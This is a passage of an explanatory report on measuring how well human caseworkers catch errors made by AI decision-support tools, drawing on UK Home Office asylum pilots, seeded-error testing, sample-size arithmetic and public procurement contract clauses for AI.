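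The researchers then changed the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases gave them a sense of working together. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, with good reason, since it changed the assistant only once during the study. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing connection between what reviewers do and what happens afterwards.

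The study covered eight tutors with a few conversations a week, a very different setting from a benefits office, and it didn't measure how many errors they caught. A filter would also be risky in a benefits office if it let caseworkers avoid the difficult files. The complaint about feedback probably applies there too. Every month, the city could send each caseworker the results of his overrides and of any appeals, and tell him what it has done about the register.

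## Testing the reviewer and the system together

An agency that adopts one of these designs has to measure for itself how many errors its reviewers catch, by having them use the software on cases where someone else already knows the right answer.

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, came fairly close to testing the reviewer and the system together in 2024. It piloted two AI tools with working officials and comparison groups, and published the results. It learned how much time the tools saved, but very little about what happens when they are wrong.

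### The 2024 asylum pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the design and results of trials of two AI tools. One summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries and summarises what it finds.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
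|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Effect on decision quality | None found | None found |

The tool's 23-minute saving was 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while officials wrote the decision. The department treated the results as indicative because officials logged their own cases and it chose the offices based on availability.

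Assessors used Calibre, the department's quality-assurance tool, to review a sample of decisions. They upheld a similar share in both groups, and none of the reasons they gave for faulting a decision involved the summary tool.

That is weak evidence of no effect. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that 51% of sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025, against a target of 75%. At a rate near 51%, the comparison would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points even if assessors had scored all 429 cases in the summary pilot. It could easily have missed a fall to 45% caused by the tool.

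The scores themselves are also unreliable. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers also run second checks on the assessors' work, and only 38% of those checks on decisions had a satisfactory result.

### Errors the officials never saw

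In the summary pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. This protected the claimants and was surely right for a first trial on real asylum cases. But it left officials with almost no wrong summaries to catch, so the pilot was a poor test of whether they would notice errors.

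If the 334 logged cases were the 91% of summaries that the specialists kept, they removed about 33. The department could have used those 33 later in an exercise on closed cases with other officials. Even 33 summaries would have given a rough catch rate, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

The screening affects the time savings too. The 23-minute figure comes only from summaries that specialists had already approved, and it doesn't include the specialists' own time. A wrong summary might save an official just as much time if he believes it, or slow him down if he notices that it contradicts the transcript.

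The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said this reduced the time they saved. Only 42% of the 26 survey respondents thought the summary gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it.

The department interviewed 11 users about over-reliance, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decision. They may have been right, but reliance they had not noticed would not show up in interviews.

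### Whether officials still read the transcript

The department holds that a wrong summary can't decide a claim because officials don't rely on it. Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in an answer titled *Asylum* that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. Quality checks also cover whether they considered every document.

Three barristers wrote *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. They argue that AI summaries can hardly save time if officials also read all the original material. They suspect that officials will come to rely on the summaries, and that a decision could then be unlawful because it overlooked relevant evidence. They also conclude that claimants have a right to know about the tools and see the summaries, and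 that withholding this information is likely to be unlawful. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, and no court has ruled on it.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, makes the point about time more bluntly. The pilot measured minutes spent reviewing the transcript, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, since people read faster when they know the outline of a story, and pilot users said the summary refreshed their memory of the case. Still, a third is a lot of reading time to save just by knowing the outline beforehand. The department could find out whether officials are skipping parts of the transcript by recording which pages they open and for how long.

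The barristers describe the quality measure as a comparison of outcomes, which is slightly unfair because Calibre assessors also score errors in how an official considered a claim. But the barristers are right that nobody measured whether the summaries contained the facts that mattered to each claim, or whether officials found those facts when a summary left them out.

The opinion is less convincing about the search tool because it assumes that this tool gives no references either. Pilot users reported getting enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

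### After the launch

All asylum officials had the search tool by July 2025. Norris wrote in one answer that the summary tool went live on 27 April 2026, but in another answer, published the next day, that it was not yet operational. A week before the launch, Norris still gave Parliament the 9% error rate from the pilot.

The live arrangement differs from the one the department piloted. In the pilot, a specialist checked each summary before it reached the official. Specialists now check only a sample, so most summaries, including faulty ones, go straight to the official.

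Illingworth reports that 139 of 203 sampled summaries passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. Specialists gave 56 summaries a second review and failed 30, or 15% of the full sample. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* points out that these rates are higher than in the pilot.

The pilot and the current check use different criteria. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Now a summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a poor score for that can't fail a summary by itself. Some summaries that pass today might therefore have failed in the pilot. It seems wrong to exclude omissions from the grounds for failure, because the tool's readers can't easily see them.

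The Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That figure rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases, which looks too high because the backlog of undecided claims had fallen below 50,000 in November 2025. The percentage also matters less than it seems to. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, they know the failure rate to within about 6 percentage points, whether the tool wrote 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The more serious gap is that they did not check what officials did with the summaries.

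Officials can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool wrote only 10,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, there would have been 1,500 to report. Officials may have noticed hundreds of those and used the transcript instead without reporting them, so the seven reports don't show what share of faulty summaries officials catch.

A minister confirmed in August that specialists have stopped testing the search tool, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In October the Home Office said it regularly monitors both tools and will publish updated evaluations (Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026)).

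Critics can also read too much into the available figures, which don't show that the summaries slow officials down. EIN reports the Open Rights Group's finding that monthly asylum decisions have fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same months of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. But the backlog had shrunk and staff turnover was high, and without a comparison group nobody can separate their effects from the tool's.

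The same gap appears in other trials. PlanAssist, a Google DeepMind tool, drafts reports on applications for home extensions in England. In trials at three councils, it cut officers' assessment time by 58%, and officers approved more than 70% of its reports unchanged, according to OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*. An officer may leave a report unchanged because it is right or because they didn't check it. The government is now extending the tool to 15 councils, which would be a good opportunity to measure how often each happens.

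### Building a test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that testers place among real ones to see whether the reviewer corrects it. To test its housing software this way, the city could take closed applications and have two experienced officials separately work out the right decision for each from the full file, without the software. A third official would settle their disagreements.

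The city shouldn't treat the original decisions as the right answers. In 2025 a Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. A test that used those decisions as the standard would have counted many good corrections as mistakes.

The testers then alter some of the software's outputs. The errors should resemble ones the software makes, such as a wage from an old register entry or a summary without the employer's letter. Summaries that specialists have already rejected are the best source. The barristers' opinion suggests others, including facts lost from the middle of a long transcript and things a claimant implied but never stated. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that nobody outside the department knows how the pilot's faulty summaries were spread across nationalities, languages and complex cases.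 A test should therefore include different nationalities and languages, as well as complex cases.

The mix of errors in a test can greatly change the measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of false statements but only 30% of omissions, and 60% of the software's real errors are omissions while the rest are false statements. The true catch rate is then 50%, but a tester who seeds only false statements, which are easier to invent, will report 80%.

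Reviewers should see the seeded cases in their ordinary queue, while working to their usual targets. In Tuckett's survey of asylum officials, 84% said managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and officials who left had typically stayed about 11 months. A realistic test there would therefore include new staff and keep the usual targets. The seeded errors also have to be fairly rare, since a reviewer who finds a mistake in every third file will start looking for more.

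Finally, the test needs a comparison group that decides the same files without the software, and the city should assign officials to the groups at random. This invented result shows why:

| | Right decisions with the software | Right decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files where the output is correct | 98% | 92% |
| Files with a seeded error | 60% | 92% |

If the software is wrong in only 5% of real cases, officials who use it will be right 96.1% of the time, compared with 92% for those who don't, even though it makes them much less accurate on the seeded files. To calculate this overall accuracy, the city has to weight the two rows by the software's real error rate. If half the test files contained a seeded error and the city simply averaged them, the software would appear to cut accuracy from 92% to 79%.

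The weighting also shows that, with these figures, the software improves decisions overall only while its error rate is below about 16%.

### How many errors and how many cases

The number of wrong outputs determines how precisely a test measures the catch rate. For a margin of error *m* at the usual 95% confidence level, the number needed is about

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²

With a catch rate of 60% and a margin of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 92 wrong outputs. If the city waits for errors to turn up in ordinary work, it needs far more cases than that:

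| Error rate of the system | Cases for a margin of 10 points | Cases for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 460 | 1,840 |
| 5% | 1,840 | 7,380 |
| 1% | 9,200 | 36,900 |

Someone also has to establish the right answer in every one of those cases to identify the wrong outputs. With seeding, the city needs the right answer for only 92 files to measure the catch rate, which is the main practical reason to seed.

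A margin of 10 points is still wide, since a result of 60% would mean that the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. But it is enough to tell a good review from a poor one, and usually enough to check a minimum the agency has written into its contract.

A shorter test may be enough for errors that reviewers ought to catch nearly every time, such as a wage that contradicts the payslip next to it. If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, their miss rate is probably below about 5%, because at a true miss rate of 5% the chance of catching all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. If they miss one, the test needs 93 seeded errors to support the same conclusion. Given the catch rates in the experiments, few agencies should expect a perfect score on anything harder.

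Measuring the false override rate requires a larger sample because the rate is small and close to the break-even point. To measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the city needs about 750 correct outputs. To save work, it can take about 790 ordinary cases and have the panel examine only those where the reviewer changed the output. At the override rate in the opening example, that is about 40 files.

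Comparing two groups takes even more seeded files. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% correct decisions, the city needs about 80 files per group. For a difference between 60% and 70%, it needs about 350 per group.

### Why ten reviewers are not enough

All these figures assume that each result is independent of the others, which is untrue when the same person reviews many files. A careless reviewer who sees fifty seeded errors mostly reveals fifty times that he is careless. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

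1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *k* is the number of seeded errors per reviewer and *ρ* measures how much reviewers differ from one another. A *ρ* of 0.1 would mean that, around an average of 60%, about two-thirds of reviewers have catch rates between 45% and 75%. That spread is an assumption, but a fairly modest one considering how much the radiologists differed by experience.

| Reviewers in the test | Seeded errors needed | Per reviewer | Ordinary cases needed without seeding, at a 5% error rate |
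|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 108 | 3 | 2,150 |
| 20 | 153 | 8 | 3,070 |
| 10 | 1,035 | 104 | 20,700 |
| 9 or fewer | No number is enough | | |

With nine reviewers, the test can't reach a 10-point margin however many files they read, because the uncertainty comes from which nine people took part. Adding reviewers is therefore more useful than adding files.

This matters if the city wants to predict how future staff will perform. If it has only six caseworkers and wants to know how those six perform this year, it can test them all, and roughly 92 errors split among them are enough. Small agencies that use the same software could also pool their tests, as Rotterdam and the Leiden region could with Avola. They should report each agency's results separately, since caseloads may differ.

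### Keeping real applicants out of it

An agency must never let a seeded error reach a real decision. The easiest way to ensure this is to test reviewers in a separate exercise on copies of closed files, where their decisions have no effect. But reviewers will know that it is a test and will probably read more carefully than usual, so the catch rate is best treated as an upper limit.

The test is more realistic if the copies go into the ordinary queue. The city changes names and other identifying details, and gives each copy a hidden mark that stops the system from sending a letter or making a payment. The city should test the mark on harmless cases first. Asylum files need particular care, because a claimant's story can identify her even without her name, and some files will be too distinctive to use.

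The copies take up time that reviewers would have spent on real applicants. At the pilot's 49 minutes per transcript, 153 seeded files would take 125 hours to read, or a little over six hours for each of 20 officials. That is a modest amount of time for a tool that the department uses on asylum claims across the country, but the agency should reduce reviewers' targets so that the test doesn't add to the time pressure.

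It is a bad idea for testers to alter the output in a live benefits or asylum case, even if they plan to correct it before the decision takes effect. If the correction fails, the claimant loses money or protection. Even a successful correction comes after the official has formed a view of the claimant from false information, so another official would have to decide the claim from the beginning.

The agency should tell staff beforehand that some files will be tests, without saying which, and that managers won't use individual scores for discipline. A reviewer who fears a bad score may change anything that looks slightly odd, including correct outputs. After the test, reviewers should see the errors they missed. The test files become training material, so the agency will need new ones when it repeats the test after launch.

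## Writing human review into the tender and the contract

Testing reviewers and software together is more useful before an agency accepts the software. After acceptance, the agency has paid the supplier and moved staff to other work, so it has few options if reviewers catch too few errors. Testers also need the supplier's help, such as a copy of the system that accepts altered outputs, and the supplier has little reason to provide it for free after the sale. The test and its pass mark therefore belong in the tender.

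The accuracy standard should apply to the decisions that the reviewer and the system produce together. Nevada's contract for a tool to draft unemployment rulings required the tool alone to get nine out of ten decisions right. A standard like that can lead an agency to choose the wrong bid. In a hypothetical tender, bid A has slightly more accurate software, but bid B links every figure to its source, which helps reviewers catch enough errors to make the final decisions more accurate.

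| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the software | 4% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 60% |
| False override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions left in 10,000 cases | 512 | 390 |

Bid A scores higher on accuracy but leaves 122 more people with a wrong decision. Its reviewers increase the number of errors, since the software alone would get only 400 cases wrong.

### What each side has to provide

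A catch rate depends on both parties to the contract, because the agency sets the caseload and the supplier decides what appears on the caseworker's screen.

| Purpose | From the supplier | From the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what goes wrong | Error rates and known weak points | Right answers for a set of its own cases |
| Checking an output | Links to the record, dates and a measure of confidence | Enough time, and access to the whole file |
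| Disagreeing | An override that takes no more clicks than approval | Authority to use it without penalty |
| Measuring the review | Logs, and a test copy that accepts altered outputs | Reviewers working at their normal caseload |
| Stopping | A separate switch for each step | Staff who can do the work by hand |

Some suppliers don't have everything in the middle column. A company that sells a benefits tool may build it on a larger firm's language model and know little about how that firm trained or tested it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on this problem in hiring software. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they argue that the missing information makes it harder for the seller to prove compliance with the AI Act and for the buyer to keep meaningful oversight. BSA, a trade association for software companies, made a similar complaint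 about draft US contract terms in 2026, arguing that most of the duties concerned measures that only the model's original developer controls.

That is a good reason to ask bidders early which model they use and what its developer has agreed to tell them. It is a much weaker reason to drop a requirement on catch rates, because an agency can count how many errors its caseworkers correct without knowing how the model was trained. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a June 2026 draft of US contract terms for language models exempted suppliers from disclosing source code, model weights and trade secrets, but a joint test requires none of these.

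### What current contract terms ask for

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary template that a public body can attach to a contract. Their section on human oversight largely repeats the AI Act's list of what a reviewer must be able to do, and does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. An optional clause obliges the supplier to carry out the oversight measures in an annex, but that annex and the one on accuracy are blank for the agency to fill in.

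An agency could still build a joint test on these clauses. The supplier must test whether its safeguards work under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including misuse that results from foreseeable human behaviour. If the agency asks, the supplier must test in the agency's environment, and any test must use metrics and thresholds that the parties have set beforehand. A caseworker who signs drafts without reading them is surely foreseeable, so the catch rate could be one of those metrics. However, the clauses cover only risks that design or technical information can reduce, so a supplier could reasonably argue that the agency is responsible for a workload of two hundred drafts a day.

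US federal agencies must follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. It deals with human oversight only indirectly, by requiring contracts for high-impact uses to comply with its companion memo, M-25-21. Under that memo, according to the National Law Review, agencies ensure oversight by training people and putting safeguards for human intervention in place. M-25-22 is much stronger on testing. Agencies must test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. When they run their own evaluations later, they must use data that resembles real cases and that the supplier should not be able to see. But these tests evaluate the software, and a system could pass them all without a caseworker ever using it.

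The newest terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the federal government. Its clause on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026, after two drafts. The supplier must provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may also run automated assessments of the model for truthfulness, safety and other factors. These assessments can measure the model's error rate but not reviewers' catch rate, because no reviewer takes part. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, so the wording may still change.

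| | Must the supplier make oversight possible? | What the buyer can have tested | Must anyone show that reviewers catch errors? | Where an agency could add that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Yes, including override and stop | The system and its safeguards | No | The blank annexes on oversight and accuracy |
| M-25-22 | Only through its companion memo | The system, on the agency's own data | No | Performance-based terms |
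| GSA clause | Yes, by commercially reasonable means | The language model | No | The requirements of the individual order |

The GSA clause also covers less software than the others. It applies only if a language model is a material feature of the purchase, so it would not cover a conventional fraud score or a rule-based benefits tool. An agency may use the EU template even for an algorithm that the AI Act doesn't count as AI, so Rotterdam could attach it to a contract for a tool like Avola.

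Buyers elsewhere may start from the AI model clauses of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, the UK government's procurement guidance, the IEEE 3119 procurement standard, or the templates of the GovAI Coalition, a group made up mostly of American local governments. An agency should check that the text it uses specifies how many errors reviewers must catch, and add that requirement if it is missing.

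### Stating what the software may do

The tender should list each step the software will perform, with its stage, its automation level and the official who can change the result. For the housing tool, the entry might read: "The software condenses the file to one page and recommends a decision. It does not send letters, and every document stays visible to the caseworker." A bidder whose product sends letters by default then knows it must turn that feature off.

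The list also gives the agency some protection later. Under the European Commission's clauses, an unplanned change to the system's "intended purpose" is a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment by the supplier and entitles the agency to an audit. If the contract defines the purpose as recommending decisions, an update that makes the system send them itself would be hard to present as routine maintenance.

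The definition of intended purpose also draws on the supplier's sales materials and statements. If a salesperson promises that caseworkers can check a draft in five minutes, that is arguably a condition of use. Agencies should therefore keep the supplier's slides as a record of such promises.

Suppliers can add AI features without a tender, for example a button in an existing case-management system that summarises the file. Such a button can change a caseworker's job as much as a new purchase would. Under M-25-22, agencies should consider requiring notice before a supplier adds new AI features to a service under contract. The memo exempts common commercial products such as word processors, but the exemption probably doesn't apply if people use them mainly for their AI functions. The GSA clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. An agency can add terms like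 these to an old contract when it renews, and M-25-22 also applies to renewals.

### Asking for error rates that mean something

An agency learns very little about the cases that matter most from a bid that promises 95% accuracy. Suppose the agency handles 80,000 simple claims and 20,000 complicated ones a year, and the software gets 2% of the simple claims and 17% of the complicated ones wrong. That makes 1,600 errors on simple claims and 3,400 on complicated ones, for an overall error rate of 5%. The software would be more than eight times as likely to make an error on a claim from someone with two jobs and a recent change of hours as on one from someone with a steady salary.

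The tender should ask for error rates by type of case and by group of claimants, with wrong refusals counted separately from wrong grants. The EU template supports this by requiring the supplier's technical documentation to include accuracy for the specific groups on which the agency will use the system, along with signed and dated test reports.

Bidders should also give the number of cases behind each percentage. If a supplier tested 200 files from one group and found an error rate of 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. A small supplier may reasonably have no more files than that, but the agency needs to know the sample size.

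Even an honest performance figure from a supplier is based on another agency's claimants. A tool that one city tested against an up-to-date income register will do worse in a city where the register is months behind. Before awarding the contract, the agency should test the leading bidders' tools on a few hundred of its own closed cases, for which its officials have worked out the right answers. The contract should forbid suppliers from keeping these files or training on them, since that would make the next test too easy.

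### The review time behind a promised saving

Suppliers sell decision support largely on the time it saves, and that saving depends on how long human review takes. For an agency with 100,000 cases a year, review at 5 minutes per case takes about 8,300 hours, or 5.6 full-time staff who each work 1,500 hours a year. At 20 minutes per case, it takes about 33,300 hours, or 22 staff.

Suppose deciding a case by hand takes 30 minutes, an hour of staff time costs €40 and the software costs €800,000 a year. Without the software, the work takes 50,000 hours and costs €2 million.

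| Review time per case | Hours a year | Full-time staff | Staff cost saved | Saving after paying for the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8,300 | 5.6 | €1,670,000 | €870,000 |
| 10 minutes | 16,700 | 11 | €1,330,000 | €530,000 |
| 18 minutes | 30,000 | 20 | €800,000 | €0 |
| 20 minutes | 33,300 | 22 | €670,000 | −€130,000 |

With *N* cases, an hourly cost *w*, *m* minutes per case by hand, *r* minutes per review and a software price *L*, the yearly saving is

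*Nw*(*m* − *r*)/60 − *L*

In this example, every extra minute of review costs about €67,000 a year. A bidder can therefore make a loss look like a large saving by assuming a quick review, and nobody will notice if the bid doesn't state the assumption. The tender should require each bidder to state its assumed review time, and the acceptance test should measure the actual time. Five minutes may be enough to compare a wage with a payslip, but Nevada's referees were expected to need ten to thirty minutes to check a draft for an unemployment appeal.

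The quick review may also be worse than no review. Suppose the software gets 5% of decisions wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of these errors in 5 minutes or 60% in 20 minutes. At either speed, they also wrongly override 2% of correct decisions. Without review, there would be 5,000 wrong decisions a year, compared with 5,900 after the quick review and 3,900 after the slow one. The slow review takes 25,000 more hours than the quick one and prevents 2,000 more wrong decisions, so preventing each one takes 12.5 extra hours, which cost €500. That seems a low price for keeping a family from wrongly losing its rent assistance. However, nobody has measured how catch rates in casework change with review time, so an agency would have to test both speeds.

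An agency that doesn't have the staff to review every case for 20 minutes could review only the proposed refusals. If those make up 30% of cases, the review takes 10,000 hours, or 6.7 staff, which is not much more than reviewing every case for 5 minutes. The approvals would then be automated decisions, subject to the legal safeguards that apply to them.

### A joint test before acceptance

The requirement itself can be short. This version suits an agency with about 20 caseworkers:

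> Before acceptance, 20 of the agency's caseworkers will each decide 80 closed cases with the system, at their normal caseload and within the average review time stated in the bid. The agency will choose the cases and place 160 known errors among them, without showing either to the supplier. The system passes if the caseworkers correct at least 96 of the 160 errors and wrongly change no more than 28 of the other 1,440 outputs. If it fails, the supplier may improve it and repeat the test once, with new cases. If it fails again, the agency may end the contract without further payment.

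These numbers amount to a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of about 2%. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, 3.9% of decisions would still be wrong after review. The contract should also cap the software's own error rate. Otherwise a supplier could pass by selling a worse product, because frequent, glaring errors are easy to catch.

Chance affects the result, and both sides should know by how much. If caseworkers differ from one another as much as in the earlier sample-size example, a system with a true catch rate of 50% would pass only about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 66% would pass about 90% of the time. A system at exactly 60% would fail about half the time, so a careful supplier will aim higher than that, and allowing the retest is fair.

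Suppliers will reasonably object that they don't employ the caseworkers. To address this, the contract should also state the caseload, training and time per case that the agency gave caseworkers during the test. If the agency later gives each caseworker twice as many files, it can't hold the supplier to the test result.

Judging by the radiologists and students in the experiments, every bidder might fall short of 60%, especially for omissions. The agency could then set separate thresholds for false statements and omissions, or buy the software only for steps where reviewers do well. Even at 20 minutes a file, the test takes about 530 hours of caseworkers' time, which costs roughly €21,000, plus the work of preparing the cases. That is under 3% of the software's price for one year.

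### Logs, source links and a way to stop

To find out later why an error got through, an agency needs a record of what the caseworker saw, which documents he opened, how long he took and which version of the software produced the output. Standard terms don't guarantee all of this. Under the EU template, the supplier keeps the logs in its control for the length of the contract and hands them over at the end. Live access is optional, and an agency that wants to check its reviewers in the first year should include it.

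In the United States, the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed logs and metadata among the data that the government would own. The final clause leaves both out of its definition of "data outputs", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The supplier must still provide an audit trail with a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as retrieving a document. That trail covers only what the software did, so an agency that also wants a record of whether the caseworker opened the employer's letter has to ask for it in the contract.

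The March draft was also more specific about sources, requiring direct links to the material behind each answer and relevant excerpts from it. An agency can copy that wording into its own requirements, and should also require a list of the documents that the summary did not use.

If the software reports how confident it is, the supplier should show that this figure matches how often the software is right. About 90% of the outputs marked 90% certain should be correct, and this should hold for each main type of case. Otherwise the agency can't safely use the figure to decide which cases go to an official.

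The right to switch the system off is now fairly standard. GSA's June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had fixed its performance problems, and the final clause lets it suspend use at any time. To use that right, an agency needs enough staff to decide cases by hand. In the example above, deciding all 100,000 cases this way takes 33 people. An agency that planned for 20-minute reviews has 22 and would be 11 short. One that planned for 5-minute reviews would be almost 28 short, and its managers would be very hesitant to switch the system off. Separate switches reduce this problem, because the agency could turn off a faulty summary tool and keep the one that sorts the post.

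### When the model changes

A test result applies to the version that the caseworkers used. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that under the GSA clause, a supplier must give 30 days' written notice before it adds or replaces a language model. If the model's developer retires it, the supplier must give notice within five business days of hearing from the developer. A change that materially worsens the model's performance or truthfulness requires notice within seven days.

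Thirty days is tight for a full retest. Each of the 20 caseworkers would need about 27 hours to review 80 files at 20 minutes each. If they spent a fifth of their working time on it, the test would take about four weeks, leaving no time to prepare new errors or dispute the result. The March draft asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to let agencies use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. This is better because the agency can keep working with the old model while it tests the new one.

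Most updates won't need the full test. The agency can first run the new version on its stored cases, which takes little staff time, and compare the errors with those of the old version. If the new version makes more errors or different ones, or if the screen has changed, the caseworkers should repeat the joint test.

An agency should also ask the supplier for notice of improvements to the model. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the catch rate measured with the old model may overstate the share they would catch with a better one.

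M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier installs it, or that the supplier go back to the previous version if it doesn't. Going back is impossible when the developer has shut the old model down, so the contract should specify what happens until a version meets the standards. This will often mean deciding cases by hand.

### Who pays when review fails

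The contract terms give little protection to a claimant whom the agency wrongly refused. Under the European Commission's template, the supplier covers third-party claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". It is debatable whether the last phrase includes a wrongly refused benefit. If the agency ends the contract for cause, the GSA clause caps the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order.

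A cap of that size would soon be used up if it also had to cover reopened cases. On an €800,000 order, the cap is €200,000, which pays for 5,000 hours of staff time, or 15,000 cases at 20 minutes each. An agency that discovers a year-old fault in its software may have to reopen 100,000 cases.

Dividing the cost by cause would be fairer. If the software's error rate is 8% when the bid promised 5%, the supplier should pay for reopening the affected cases. If the agency has cut review time from 20 minutes to 5, the agency should pay. The two sides can often identify the cause from the logs. When both have kept to the contract, the agency bears the cost of the remaining errors. With 100,000 cases a year and a remaining error rate of 3.9%, it should budget for correcting 3,900 wrong decisions a year. Putting that number in the contract would be uncomfortable, but the agency has already agreed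 to that level of error.

The contract should also bar the supplier from using an official's approval of the output as a defence when the software is wrong. Otherwise, responsibility for a software error shifts from the supplier to the agency whenever an official signs off, and within the agency probably to the caseworker. Suppliers have some reason to prefer this. BSA asked GSA for terms that promote disclosure and "customer responsibility" over detailed rules. That is sensible for choices the customer controls, such as the caseload, but much less so for an omission that nothing on the screen reveals.

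The EU template has a good rule for audits, which agencies could extend to retests. The agency pays the auditor and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but the supplier gets no fee if the audit finds that it has broken the agreement.

### Small suppliers and inexperienced buyers

Demanding terms can drive small firms out of a tender. PSC (2026), an association of US government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce the compliance burden. GSA softened the text after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. The clause now has a narrower scope and requires suppliers to make their "best efforts" when they vet subcontractors.

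Paperwork is probably a bigger obstacle for a small firm than a joint test. Under the EU template for high-risk systems, a supplier needs a documented quality management system that covers at least twelve subjects, from data storage to an accountability framework. A large company has a department to handle this, but a small firm does not. If the agency runs and pays for the joint test, a firm of ten people with a well-designed screen can beat a large company with a poor one. A failed test could still ruin a small firm that has worked for months without income, so the agency should pay for the trial stage whatever the result.

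Some purchases don't need any of these terms. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* argues that even the light version of the EU clauses, which the Commission wrote for systems that aren't high-risk, may be excessive in many cases. Its example is software that drafts marketing text for a department that checks the text and takes responsibility for it. A supplier of a tool that drafts benefit refusals can't use this example to argue for lighter terms, because a wrong refusal could leave someone without a home.

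The objection that agencies lack the skill to enforce such terms is harder to answer. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, pointed out in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that buyers who use the light version must decide which clauses and standards apply. He was writing about the 2023 edition, but the blank annexes in the current high-risk template leave buyers with much the same problem. An agency that doesn't know what good oversight looks like will leave the annexes blank or let the supplier fill them in. Even a large agency may lack the skill, since the Home Office has its own technical specialists and still ran a pilot that couldn't measure a catch rate.

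A numerical threshold makes enforcement easier. Almost any supplier can argue that people can "effectively" oversee its system, but a contract manager with no technical training can see that 84 corrected errors are fewer than 96. Preparing the cases and the known errors takes skill, though cities that buy the same tool could share that work. M-25-22 provides for an online collection of contract language and tools for AI purchases, but only the federal executive branch can use it, so a city would have to find its own partners.

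Sharing the work doesn't help an agency that can't realistically reject the software. If it has already promised the savings to its finance department and let its caseworkers go, it will probably accept a system that scored 84. An agency should therefore keep enough staff to decide cases by hand until the system has passed.

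## Checking after launch that review still works

A joint test shows how reviewers performed in one month, on one version of the software. After that, staff leave, caseloads grow and the supplier updates the model. The override rate is the easiest figure to track, because the software can record every change a reviewer makes, but this rate can stay the same while the number of wrong decisions doubles.

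### The same override rate with twice the errors

In the opening example, the system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. Suppose that a year later they catch only 20% and wrongly change 4.1%.

| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 300 | 100 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 190 | 390 |
| Outputs changed | 490 (4.9%) | 490 (4.9%) |
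| Wrong decisions left | 390 (3.9%) | 790 (7.9%) |

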